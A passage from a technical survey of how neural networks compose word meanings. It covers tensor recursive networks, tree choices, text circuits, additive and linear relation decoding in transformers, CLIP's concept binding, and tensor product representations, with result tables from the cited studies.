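For each entry of p, the network uses a slice of V to multiply every pair of entries in x together, scale each product by a learned weight, and add up the results. With 30-entry vectors, V has 60 × 60 × 30 = 108,000 numbers, however large the vocabulary is. Part of V pairs the entries of a with those of b, and contracting that part with the vector for *not* gives a matrix that acts on *good*. So every word still has a matrix, but the network computes it from the word's vector.

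For training data, they parsed 11,855 sentences from film reviews and had three people rate every phrase in the parses, 215,154 phrases in all. The network could therefore learn what *very good* should contribute, as well as what the whole sentence meant. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Five ratings, all phrases | Positive or negative, whole sentences | Reversal of negated positive sentences |
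|---|---|---|---|
| averaged word vectors | 73.3 | 80.1 | not reported |
| classifier using single words and word pairs | 71.0 | 83.1 | 19.0 |
| plain recursive network | 79.0 | 82.4 | 33.3 |
| matrix-vector network | 78.7 | 82.9 | 52.4 |
| tensor network | 80.7 | 85.4 | 71.4 |

A classifier that used only words and adjacent word pairs beat both older recursive networks on whole sentences. Much of the progress since 2012 therefore came from the new ratings, which helped every method.

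Negation is better evidence for the tensor, though the first test used only 21 positive sentences. When these were negated, the tensor network changed its prediction from positive to negative for 15 of them, and the matrix-vector network for 11. A network could pass this test by treating any sentence with *not* as negative, so Socher and colleagues also negated some negative sentences and checked whether the networks rated them as less negative. The tensor network did so for 81.8% of these and the matrix-vector network for 54.6%.

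All the recursive networks in the table followed the same parses, so differences in their results are evidence that some composition functions are better than others. Testing whether the parse itself helped requires training the same network on different trees.

### Replacing the parse

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, did this with three kinds of tree that ignore what the words are:

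| Tree | Grouping of *the old dogs chase cats* |
|---|---|
| parse | ((the (old dogs)) (chase cats)) |
| balanced | (((the old) dogs) (chase cats)) |
| left-branching | ((((the old) dogs) chase) cats) |
| right-branching | (the (old (dogs (chase cats)))) |

They used tree LSTMs, recursive networks with learned gates that control how much of each part to keep, and trained them separately for each kind of tree on ten tasks. They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results. The table shows five of the tasks. The first three scores are accuracies and the last two are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text:

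| Tree | Sentiment of reviews | Inference | Relation between two nouns | Translation | Reproducing the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parse | 87.5 | 81.3 | 66.6 | 19.1 | 44.3 |
| balanced | 87.7 | 81.1 | 66.2 | 19.0 | 49.4 |
| left-branching | 87.6 | 81.3 | 67.8 | 19.2 | 48.0 |
| right-branching | 87.7 | 81.0 | 68.6 | 19.7 | 54.7 |
| no tree (ordinary LSTM) | 87.8 | 82.6 | 66.1 | 19.1 | 46.9 |

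The parse gave no advantage on sentiment, the task recursive networks had become known for, and it was the worst tree for reproducing the sentence. Right-branching trees resemble English syntax in places, as in *dogs (chase cats)*, but left-branching trees resemble it much less and still did about as well as the parse.

Shi and colleagues explain the differences by how far information travels. In a 16-word sentence, a balanced tree passes every word through four merges, while a left-branching tree passes the first word through 15. A right-branching tree keeps the first words close to the final vector. This helps when the network writes a sentence from left to right, because an early mistake harms the rest of the sentence. As a check, they measured how much the sentence vector changes when each word's vector changes slightly, and found that right-branching networks responded most to words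 near the beginning.

A network can also succeed at these tasks without composing meanings as it goes up the tree. A merging function that is flexible enough can store a list of words in the vector and leave the final classifier to interpret them. Any tree that preserves the list is then enough. The task of reproducing the sentence rewards this kind of storage.

### Trees that networks learn for themselves

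Some networks learn to build their own trees, with no examples of correct parses. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) studied two of them in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* One, ST-Gumbel, scores every pair of neighbouring words or phrases, merges the highest-scoring pair and repeats. The other, RL-SPINN, reads from left to right and uses reinforcement learning to learn when to merge.

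The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Williams and colleagues ran most of the networks in two versions. In one, a recurrent network first read the whole sentence in both directions, so that each word's vector already reflected its neighbours. In the other, each word entered the tree with only its own vector. These are the accuracies of the best of five runs:

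| Source of the tree | Words with context | Words alone |
|---|---|---|
| parser | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| random | 68.0 | 66.2 |
| balanced | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| ST-Gumbel | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 67.4 |
| no tree (ordinary LSTM) | 69.1 | not tested |

When each word was encoded separately, the parser's trees beat random ones by 1.4 percentage points, a weak sign that syntax helps if the tree is the only way for words to interact. When the word vectors included context, the advantage almost disappeared. The vector for *dogs* could already encode that they chase cats before the tree combined any words, so the tree no longer showed where the words had been combined.

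Williams and colleagues tested whether ST-Gumbel's good score meant it had found a better grammar than the linguists'. They compared its trees with a hand-parsed collection of newspaper text, using F1 to measure how many phrases two sets of trees share. ST-Gumbel scored 19.0, slightly below random trees at 21.3, while networks trained to imitate a parser scored about 54. Separate runs of ST-Gumbel also found different grammars, although their trees agreed with each other more than random trees would (an F1 of 49.9, compared with 32.6).

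RL-SPINN's runs agreed with each other far more, at 92.7, but only because nearly all its trees were left-branching, which amounts to reading the sentence one word at a time. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that a network has found something meaningful.

ST-Gumbel's trees did show some regular patterns. The model joined the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, versus about 50% for random trees, producing phrases such as *Kings frequently*. It joined a negation to the following word about 67% of the time, versus 34% for random trees, which is right for some sentences and wrong for others. Its trees were also shallow, with an average depth of 4.1 compared with 5.7 for the parser's, so information passed through fewer steps to reach the top of the tree.

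Unlike with a tree recovered by a probe, we know the network used ST-Gumbel's tree, because the program merges vectors in that order. But in one sentence it grouped *we briefly* and *discussed the*. Williams and colleagues point out that, read as ordinary syntax, this would mean that people who are brief did the discussing. So even though we know the exact order in which the vectors were combined, that doesn't tell us what the intermediate vectors meant.

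### Phrase vectors in transformers

A syntactic language model predicts brackets as well as words, so that it writes out a parse along with the sentence. In the compositional version, closing a bracket also triggers the calculation of a vector for the completed phrase. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, compared 16 such models, which differed in four respects:

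- whether phrases could have only two parts or any number;
- whether the model predicted opening and closing brackets, or only closing ones;
- whether the main transformer or a small separate network calculated the phrase vector;
- whether later steps could still see the parts of a completed phrase, or only its vector.

The models were the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, and learned from the same news text with parses from an automatic parser. Two baselines were a transformer that predicted only words and one that predicted brackets too but calculated no phrase vectors. The table compares these with two compositional models that differ only in whether the parts stay visible. Both of them use two-part phrases, closing brackets and a separate network:

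| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Syntactic tests | Summarisation | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| words only | 17.31 | 64.1 | 18.82 | 5.6 |
| words and brackets | 19.97 | 73.1 | 20.88 | 50.9 |
| phrase vectors, parts visible | 20.51 | 80.1 | 20.33 | 26.1 |
| phrase vectors, parts hidden | 24.15 | 82.4 | 16.02 | 27.8 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The syntactic models' perplexities are upper bounds, because Zhao and colleagues could sum the probabilities of only 300 sampled parses per sentence. The syntactic tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the right continuation than to a wrong one, for instance to a plural verb after a plural subject. The summarisation score measures overlap with a human summary. The syntactic models had some help on this task, since they also received parses of the article.

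Unlike in the 2018 results, real syntax mattered here. When Zhao and colleagues trained the bracket-predicting model on left-branching or right-branching trees, its score on the syntactic tests fell from 73.1 to 54.2 and 42.5 respectively, both below the score of the model without brackets. One reason for the difference is that these tests measure syntax directly. Another is that real brackets act as extra training data about where phrases begin and end, which trivial brackets don't provide.

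Calculating phrase vectors contributed less than the brackets did. The bracket-only model in the table allows phrases with any number of parts. With two-part phrases and only closing brackets, a model without phrase vectors scored 78.6, and the four compositional models with the same kind of brackets scored between 77.5 and 82.4. Compositional models could also do much worse, and all four that used the small separate network for phrases with any number of parts scored between 40.8 and 51.9.

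We can conclude more from the diagram when the parts of a phrase are hidden. If the words of *the old dogs* remain visible, the model can calculate a vector for the phrase without using it, and get what it needs from the words. If they are hidden, later steps can get information about the phrase only from its vector. In this comparison, hiding the words improved the syntactic score slightly but made prediction and summarisation much worse. The model that hid them also took about five times as long per token as the transformer that predicted only words, and some of the other designs took up to 15 times as long.

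### Compositional and interpretable

Other researchers build models from grammar mainly so that people can understand them. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) defines a compositional model as a structure and a semantics. The structure is a set of wires and boxes, with rules for connecting them and any equations they must satisfy. The semantics assigns each wire a space and each box a process, such as a matrix, a neural network or a quantum operation. As in DisCoCat, a functor maps the structure to the semantics.

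A transformer also meets this definition, since we can draw its attention heads and layers as boxes. Tull and colleagues therefore treat interpretation as a separate ingredient, a mapping from some or all of the model's pieces to concepts people understand. The mapping can be abstract, with a wire standing for brightness, or concrete, with 0 on that wire meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. They call a model compositionally interpretable if it has many interpreted pieces that can be recombined in meaningful ways.

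A modeller can easily supply the abstract part by naming a box *chase* before training starts, but the concrete part depends on what the box learns. Tull and colleagues leave open how to learn models with this kind of meaningful structure from data.

### Stories as circuits

Their main linguistic example is DisCoCirc, a successor to DisCoCat that can combine sentences into whole texts. Each character or object has a wire that runs through the text, and each sentence changes the states of the wires it mentions:

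```
     Bob              Alice            John
      │                 │                │
[walks north]     [walks south]    [walks north]
      │                 │                │
[          follows          ]            │
      │                 │                │
```

*Distilling Text into Circuits* (2023) explains that drawing such a circuit requires resolving pronouns first, because *she* has to continue an existing wire. *A Pipeline For Discourse Circuits From CCG* (2023) describes software that converts text into circuits, and compares reading a new sentence to adding a piece to the circuit built so far.

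Tull and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation that such a diagram allows, which we can try on this story:

- No path connects John to Bob or Alice, so nothing John does can affect whether they are going the same way. This holds whatever the boxes have learned.
- We can replace *follows* with another box and see how the answer changes, which is a causal intervention on a part with a name.
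- If two boxes satisfy an equation, such as *turns around* twice being the same as doing nothing, we can use it to simplify the diagram and explain the answer. This requires the learned boxes to obey the equation.

In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) trained text circuits on stories about actors who walk north or south, turn around, follow each other or go the opposite way from someone else. The question is always whether two of the actors are going the same way. To answer it, the model builds a circuit for each possible answer and chooses the one that overlaps more with the story's circuit. Each actor's wire is a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer.

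The training stories had up to eight actors. Accuracy did not fall significantly in simulated stories with 9 to 20 actors, or in a sample of stories with up to 30 actors that ran on a quantum computer. An LSTM, a transformer trained on the same stories and GPT-4 all did no better than guessing on the longer ones.

The experiment supports the idea that correctly learned parts can be reused in larger structures, but the circuits were given the grammar and a separate wire for every actor, which the other models had to work out from the text. Duneau and colleagues also supplied part of the meaning by defining *goes in the opposite direction of* as *follows* and then *turns around*. They used the stories with 9 to 20 actors to choose among trained models, so only the longer stories were a fully independent test. GPT-4 is also several generations behind the models of late 2026.

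### Looking inside the boxes

Duneau and colleagues then examined what the boxes had learned. We can picture the state of one qubit as a point on or inside a sphere. In the two-direction model, north and south were near opposite poles, and *turns around* was roughly a half-turn, as its name suggests.

It was only approximately a half-turn, however. Turning around 30 times should leave an actor facing the original way, but in the model it had nearly the same effect as turning around once. An error of about 6 degrees per turn would explain this, because 30 such errors add up to another half-turn. The equation for *turns around* therefore explains the model's behavior well on short stories but fails when a story has enough turns.

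A second model had four directions. An exact solution would need two qubits per actor, but the model had only one and learned an approximation. By studying the boxes, Duneau and colleagues could predict which stories it was likely to get wrong. Such stories made up about half of the 25-actor sample, where accuracy dropped. Predicting failures from the parts is much stronger evidence of interpretability than a readable diagram. But the parts were unusually simple, since three numbers are enough to describe any rotation of a sphere. A box that contained a neural network with hundreds of dimensions would be as hard to study as a layer of any other network.

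*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* tests how much the contents of the boxes matter by filling the same kind of circuit with either quantum operations or neural networks. Its stories include sentences such as *Alice moved to the park* and *Alice grabbed the milk*. The tests compare accuracy on one set of stories with accuracy on another that requires generalisation, using the score

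(1 − 2 × drop in accuracy) × original accuracy

A model that falls from 95% to 85% scores (1 − 0.2) × 0.95 = 0.76. The quantum and neural models scored within 5% of each other on longer stories and on stories with synonyms, but differed by at least 10% on new combinations of familiar words. The neural models were also more prone to overfitting. Both kinds of model followed the grammar's wiring, so the wiring alone cannot have determined how well they generalised.

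The paper distinguishes a model that computes its answer through the diagram, which it calls syntactically compositional, from one that only behaves as if it did, which it calls semantically compositional. Text circuits are syntactically compositional by design. Tests of generalisation check only a model's answers, so for an ordinary network they can provide evidence only of semantic compositionality.

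Even with the first property, a box can do something its name doesn't suggest. One example in the paper is *Mary believes that grass is green*. Being green may be the same as reflecting light of a certain wavelength, but Mary may not know this, so replacing one description with the other can make the sentence false. If both descriptions have the same meaning, a model that builds a sentence's meaning only from the meanings of its parts gives both sentences the same meaning. One solution is to store extra information in the vector for *green*, including what Mary takes the word to mean, for *believes* to select later. The diagram would stay the same, but the box labelled *green* would now contain part of the meaning of a sentence about Mary.

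## Are phrases in language models sums, or functions applied to arguments?

Recursive networks and text circuits merge vectors at points their designers chose. An ordinary language model has no such points, and whatever it does to combine *book* and *store* is spread over all its layers. Researchers can still ask, as Mitchell and Lapata did in 2008, which function of the word vectors gives the phrase vector. A plain sum comes surprisingly close for short phrases, and a matrix acting on the subject's vector often works for facts, such as which instrument Miles Davis played. In both cases, though, the model may be doing something else.

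### Adding up compounds

Researchers use Baroni and Zamparelli's method for adjectives, but now get the vectors for *book*, *store* and *bookstore* from a trained network, which reads each text separately. They fit a candidate function to some phrases and, preferably, test it on others. One advantage of a network is that it produces a vector even for a phrase nobody has written.

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried this on four models in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*. Three, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, are embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as document search. The fourth is BERT, an older transformer trained to fill in missing words. For BERT, they used the final-layer vector of the marker that opens every input.

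Their main data were 8,956 English compounds, such as *bookstore*, *hotdog* and *waterfall*. With u for the first word's vector and v for the second's, they compared six functions:

- simple addition, u + v;
- weighted addition, αu + βv;
- multiplication, u ⊙ v;
- dilation, (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u, which stretches v in the direction of u;
- ridge regression, which learns one matrix for the first word and another for the second, and adds the results;
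- a small neural network with two hidden layers.

In the table, the first number is the average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution of these cosines and that of the cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as *bookstore* and *seashell*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

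| Function | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple addition | 0.852 / 0.824 | 0.854 / 0.829 | 0.609 / 0.819 | 0.891 / 0.289 |
| weighted addition | 0.854 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.829 | 0.609 / 0.819 | 0.891 / 0.294 |
| multiplication | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| dilation | 0.854 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.829 | 0.607 / 0.818 | 0.891 / 0.293 |
| ridge regression | 0.922 / 0.829 | 0.914 / 0.831 | 0.767 / 0.830 | 0.932 / 0.501 |
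| neural network | 0.865 / 0.827 | 0.854 / 0.829 | 0.673 / 0.825 | 0.932 / 0.496 |

Ridge regression fits best, but simple addition, which has no parameters to fit, reaches 89% of its average cosine on the three newer models. For OpenAI's 3,072-entry vectors, ridge regression uses 6,144 fitted numbers to predict each entry, and there were only 8,956 compounds to fit them on. Nagar and colleagues mention setting aside a fifth of the compounds when discussing the neural network. If the ridge scores include compounds used in the fitting, they overstate ridge regression's lead over addition.

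Dilation does no better than addition because it is also a weighted sum. If the word vectors have length 1, the weight on v is 1 and the weight on u is (λ − 1) times the cosine between the two words. The fitted λ for Google was 3.1, so two words with a cosine of 0.5 get almost equal weights.

Multiplication fails completely, probably because these vectors can have negative entries. When *book* and *store* are both negative in the same entry, *bookstore* is likely to be negative there too, but the product is positive.

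BERT has the highest cosine for addition and by far the lowest divergence. This can happen if all its vectors point in roughly the same direction. Suppose *book* is (10, 2), *store* is (10, 0), *bookstore* is (10, 1) and *hamstring* is (10, −1). The sum of *book* and *store* is (20, 2), which has a cosine of 1 with *bookstore*, but also 0.98 with *hamstring*. So BERT's cosine of 0.891 tells us little unless we also know the cosines for unrelated phrases.

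Nagar and colleagues conclude that BERT is much less compositional than the newer models. They suggest several reasons, including its training task, its smaller size and how it splits words into pieces, but the comparison can't separate their effects. Embedding models are also designed to make texts comparable by cosine, whereas BERT's opening marker was not.

Addition also worked on 625 phrases that paired 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, such as *red ball* and *metal papaya*. Its average cosine was 0.921 for Google and 0.893 for Mistral. In both models, the sum of *red* and *ball* was closer to *red ball* than the paraphrase *ball is red-colored* was, and only *red-colored ball* was closer than the sum.

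Nagar and colleagues also invented 10,000 compounds, such as *zoodough* and *hemnut*. Addition fitted these slightly better than real compounds (0.862 against 0.854 for Mistral), which they take as a sign that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. The result rules out the explanation that the models had memorised each compound, but training could still have taught them a general way to handle unfamiliar ones.

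### The same words in another order

Addition gives *houseboat* and *boathouse* the same vector, although one is a boat and the other a building. The model may still distinguish them even if the average score is high, because a single vector can be close to two different ones. If two vectors have cosine c, a vector halfway between them has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each. Google's average of 0.852 is therefore possible even if the model's own vectors for *houseboat* and *boathouse* have a cosine of only 0.45.

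Nagar and colleagues' baseline of random pairs doesn't test for this. *Bookstore* shares two words with the sum of *book* and *store* and usually none with a random compound, so a vector that recorded only which words were present would pass easily. A harder test would compare the sum with other phrases made from the same words.

Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger had already controlled for word overlap in 2020. They compared the similarity of phrase vectors from several transformers with human similarity judgements, then repeated the comparison on pairs where the number of shared words did not predict those judgements. Agreement dropped, and they concluded that the vectors mostly reflected which words a phrase contained.

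Idioms offer another check, since the meaning of *hotdog* doesn't follow from *hot* and *dog*. In 2022, Emmy Liu and Graham Neubig found that an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) predicted phrase vectors from their parts fairly well. But the quality of the fit mostly didn't match people's judgments of how compositional each phrase was. Nagar and colleagues found that the fit correlated weakly with people's ratings of how predictable a compound is in the newer models (0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI and 0.22 for Mistral), while the correlation for BERT was −0.11.

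### Relations as matrices

Type-driven models treat a word like *old* as a matrix acting on a noun. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. To continue *Miles Davis plays the* with *trumpet*, the model has to get from a hidden state for Miles Davis to one that predicts *trumpet*. The layers in between are highly non-linear, but for a fixed relation their combined effect might still be close to an affine map:

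object ≈ W × subject + b

Here *subject* is the intermediate-layer hidden state at the name's last token, and *object* is the final state, from which the model predicts the next token.

Hernandez and colleagues took W from the model's derivatives rather than fitting it to pairs of subjects and objects. The derivatives measure how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of the input changes slightly. Suppose both states are single numbers, and the model turns 2 into 5 and 2.01 into 5.03. The slope is 3, so W is 3 and b is 5 − 3 × 2 = −1. For a subject of 4, the map then predicts 3 × 4 − 1 = 11, which we can compare with the model's output.

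They averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation, then multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J) because the averaged matrix underestimated how much the output changes with the subject.

They tested 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, grammar and social biases, and used only examples that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map reproduced the answer for most subjects. It failed most often when the answers were names of people or companies. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies.

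The matrix was necessary, since adding only a fixed vector to the subject's vector did much worse. Applying the map to the subject's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, also did much worse, so the early layers have to add information about Miles Davis before a matrix can extract it.

To test whether the model uses this information, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map to calculate what change to the Miles Davis state would turn the output for *trumpet* into the output for *guitar*. They then made that change during a run and checked whether the model answered *guitar*. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the map's ordinary predictions. This is much stronger evidence than a probe provides, although they chose the layer and other settings that worked best for each relation.

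They also showed that a correct map can reveal information that doesn't reach the output. They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. The model ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases, while the map, applied to the hidden state for *England*, ranked it first in 54%.

### What the matrices contain

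If each relation were a separate function, 47 relations in GPT-J would need 47 matrices with about 788 million numbers in total. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) replaced all 47 matrices with one third-order tensor built from smaller pieces. Contracting the tensor with a relation's vector gives that relation's matrix. The tensor used fewer than a million numbers and fitted the facts better than the separate matrices from the derivative method.

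To find out why so few numbers were enough, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were almost interchangeable, each scoring about 0.65 on the others' subjects. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations.

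Except in arithmetic, the tensor could produce a working matrix for a new relation only if it had learned from a very similar one. After training on some arithmetic operations, such as adding 6, it averaged 96% on others. On a larger set of 79 relations, its average accuracy for unseen subjects was only 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. Christ and colleagues trained the tensor on the correct answers, not the model's own, so their results show more about what a linear map can extract from the hidden states than about what the model does with them.

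Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, exchanged the matrices of related relations more directly. They took the map for a country's capital, kept its constant b, and replaced its matrix with the one for a country's largest city. They did the same in reverse, and for the sports and playing positions of athletes. The numbers below are correct answers:

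| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

All 22 countries have a capital that isn't their largest city, so the map can't succeed by giving the same city for both. The constant determines which question the map answers, and the matrix supplies information about the subject. If one matrix really serves several relations, the map becomes

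object ≈ W × subject + b_relation

which is a sum of one contribution from the subject and one from the relation. What looked like a different function for each relation is then closer to the additive model. The experiment covered only two pairs of similar relations, though, and for largest cities the exchange cost a third of the correct answers.

Rohweder and colleagues could also predict, without using the relation, where affine maps would work. They gave OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, prompts of the form *Miles Davis is known for* and used derivatives to see which words the subject's hidden state favoured. The higher this method ranked the model's eventual answer, the better the relation's map tended to work, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. They suggest that a map works when the subject favours the answer regardless of the relation. They also cite a 2025 finding by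 Merullo and others that the maps work better when subjects and objects often occur together in the training text.

Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. Researchers usually score only the first token of the answer. When the answer was the university a person attended, OLMo's first token was *University* for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produced this token would match the model more than half the time.

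Some failures, however, may come from using derivatives. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict a model's answers to a question about a sentence, using the model's hidden state for the sentence without the question. On questions about tense, the probe's F1 score against the answers of Gemma 2, a small model from Google, was 0.95. The derivative method scored 0.48, and a probe trained on shuffled hidden states scored 0.30. Results varied with the model, the layer and sometimes the wording of the question. When asked whether a sentence was subjective, Gemma gave nearly the same answer every time, so a probe that always predicted that answer would also have fitted well.

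A good linear fit may also be weak evidence of how a model arrives at its answer. *All or None* (2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, if two models give the same probabilities for the next token, this kind of linearity holds in both or in neither. Whether it holds would then depend only on those probabilities, whatever computation produced them. The fit can still be a clue to the computation, since *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that models more often solve a two-step task without a detectable intermediate step when the task amounts to adding a fixed vector.

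### Red cubes and blue spheres

One adjective and one noun can be paired in only one way, so a sum can fit *red ball* perfectly without representing that the redness belongs to the ball. With two objects, a sum cannot distinguish a red cube with a blue sphere from a blue cube with a red sphere, because both involve the same four concepts.

Researchers have studied this mostly in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space so that matching pairs have a high cosine similarity. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak et al., 2022) tested CLIP on artificial images, along with several composition functions from the tensor literature, including type-driven ones. CLIP handled single objects well, but its accuracy fell sharply when it had to match colours to two objects or distinguish a cube behind a sphere from a sphere behind a cube. The composition functions also did poorly,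 reaching chance level at best. Giving the captions the right kind of structure was evidently not enough to make them match the images.

Yet CLIP does well on the additive test. In Nagar and colleagues' adjective-noun experiment, addition gave it a divergence of 0.810, higher than the 0.779 for OpenAI's large embedding model. So a model can pass this test and still confuse which colour goes with which shape.

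The information isn't missing altogether. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that the failure appears when comparing images with captions, while probes can recover the pairings from either kind of vector alone. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, worked out where in the vectors this information lies. They averaged CLIP's vectors over all two-object scenes containing, say, something red, to get a vector for *red*, and over all scenes containing a red cube to get one for *red cube*. They then tried to rebuild each scene from sums of these averages. R² is the share of the variation among scenes that a sum accounts for:

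| Scene captions | Sum of four concepts | Sum of two objects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| same network, untrained | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The sum of concepts is a bag of concepts, so it is identical for both arrangements of colours, but it still accounts for 83% of the variation. Even a network with random weights is considerably additive. When Uselis and colleagues used separate averages for first and second objects, the sum of two objects accounted for 69% of the variation in the untrained network and was enough to pick the right scene out of 160,000 in 42% of cases. Part of the additive fit therefore comes from the architecture, as Nagar and colleagues suggested.

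The small remainder contained the pairings of colours with shapes. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's caption vectors, a linear probe's accuracy at identifying individual colours and shapes fell from 100% to 6%. Its accuracy at identifying whole objects, such as a red cube, barely changed, at 99%. To detect red, a linear probe needs a direction that all red objects share, and the subtraction had removed it. The probe could still identify whole objects because each one kept a distinctive vector.

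CLIP's vector for a scene is therefore close to the sum of its objects' vectors. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from a caption's vector and added another's, the result matched the vector for the intended scene 99% of the time. But they found no simple rule for building the object vectors from colours and shapes. They trained small neural networks to predict scene vectors from lists of concepts and tested them on colour–shape combinations left out of training. The predicted vectors usually contained the right concepts, but for CLIP's images they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time.

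Models of this kind can avoid CLIP's failure. Uselis and colleagues trained similar transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, and with enough variety the models recognised objects they had never encountered. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to train on about half, but with 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough.

Simple sums could not describe how these models paired concepts. The formula that worked best added one term, the entry-by-entry product of the vectors for all four concepts in the scene. Across about 500 trained models, this formula better fitted the models that generalised better. When applied to CLIP, the same formula recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

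Multiplication ignores order just as addition does, so the product alone would be the same for a red cube and a blue sphere as for a blue cube and a red sphere. The formula distinguishes them because it gives each concept, such as *red*, one vector for the first object and a different one for the second, so that position serves as a role.

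## Do language models bind words to roles as tensor products?

The formula for pairing colours with shapes used position as a role. Tensor product representations (TPRs) can do this for any structure, but Smolensky offered them as a design to build into a network. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, proposed that ordinary networks learn TPRs on their own during training. They found that a single formula could replace the hidden states of many networks with little change in the networks' output.

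### The hypothesis

On this hypothesis, a hidden state h has the form

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector of a filler, and each r is the vector of its role. The matrix W turns the summed array into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant vector. W also allows for networks whose axes are rotated, stretched or shuffled compared with those of a plain TPR.

Suppose the fillers are letters, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and the roles for first and second place are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The plain TPR for *CA* is (3, 1), which lists the letters' numbers in order. If W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and b is (5, 0), the state for *CA* is (12, 4) and the state for *AC* is (10, 4). Neither state lists the letters' numbers directly, but subtracting b and multiplying by the inverse of W recovers (3, 1) and (1, 3).

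Unbinding then recovers the filler of a given role. It uses a vector u whose inner product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role:

(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) × u = f₁(r₁ · u) + f₂(r₂ · u) + …

Every term becomes zero except the filler we want. This is why multiplying by (0.5, 0.5) recovered *dog* earlier, when the roles were (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The formula covers more than the full tensor product. For example, W can keep only the diagonal of f ⊗ r, which leaves f ⊙ r, the entry-by-entry product. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes for encoding symbolic structure in vectors are special cases of their formula. A good fit therefore supports binding by multiplication followed by addition, but doesn't identify the kind of multiplication.

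### Sums of concepts and sums of bindings

On the linear representation hypothesis, a state is just a sum of concept vectors:

h = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that definitions of the hypothesis have changed from paper to paper and are not always consistent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two assumptions that are often made together: that a state is a sum of feature vectors, and that a linear probe can read each feature from it.

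A sum of vectors for *dogs*, *chase* and *cats* is a bag of concepts, which doesn't record who chases whom. If we treat each combination of word and role as a concept, *dogs as subject* and *dogs as object* have separate vectors, and the sum distinguishes *dogs chase cats* from *cats chase dogs*. This sum also looks much like a tensor product representation (TPR), which adds up one vector, W(f ⊗ r), for each pair of filler f and role r.

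The difference is in how the vectors for different pairs are related. With 10,000 words and 100 roles, separate concepts would need a million unrelated vectors, while a TPR needs 10,100, plus W and b. Unlike a set of unrelated vectors, the TPR formula also lets us predict the vector for *dogs as subject* from the vectors for *dogs* and the subject role, even if we have never observed that combination.

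### Fitting the formula

McCoy and colleagues test their hypothesis with a procedure called DISCOVER. Take a network that has learned to reverse lists of letters. Its encoder turns *Q M Z* into a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into *Z M Q*. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a role scheme, which gives every letter a role, such as its place counting from the left.
2. Freeze the network and collect its vectors for many lists.
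3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's.
4. For new lists, give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's, and count how often the whole output is correct.

The last step checks whether the formula captures what the decoder needs, which a close fit alone can't show. Zhang and McCoy found that in one recurrent network that reversed digits, the formula accounted for only 83% of the variation in the vectors, yet the decoder got every sequence right.

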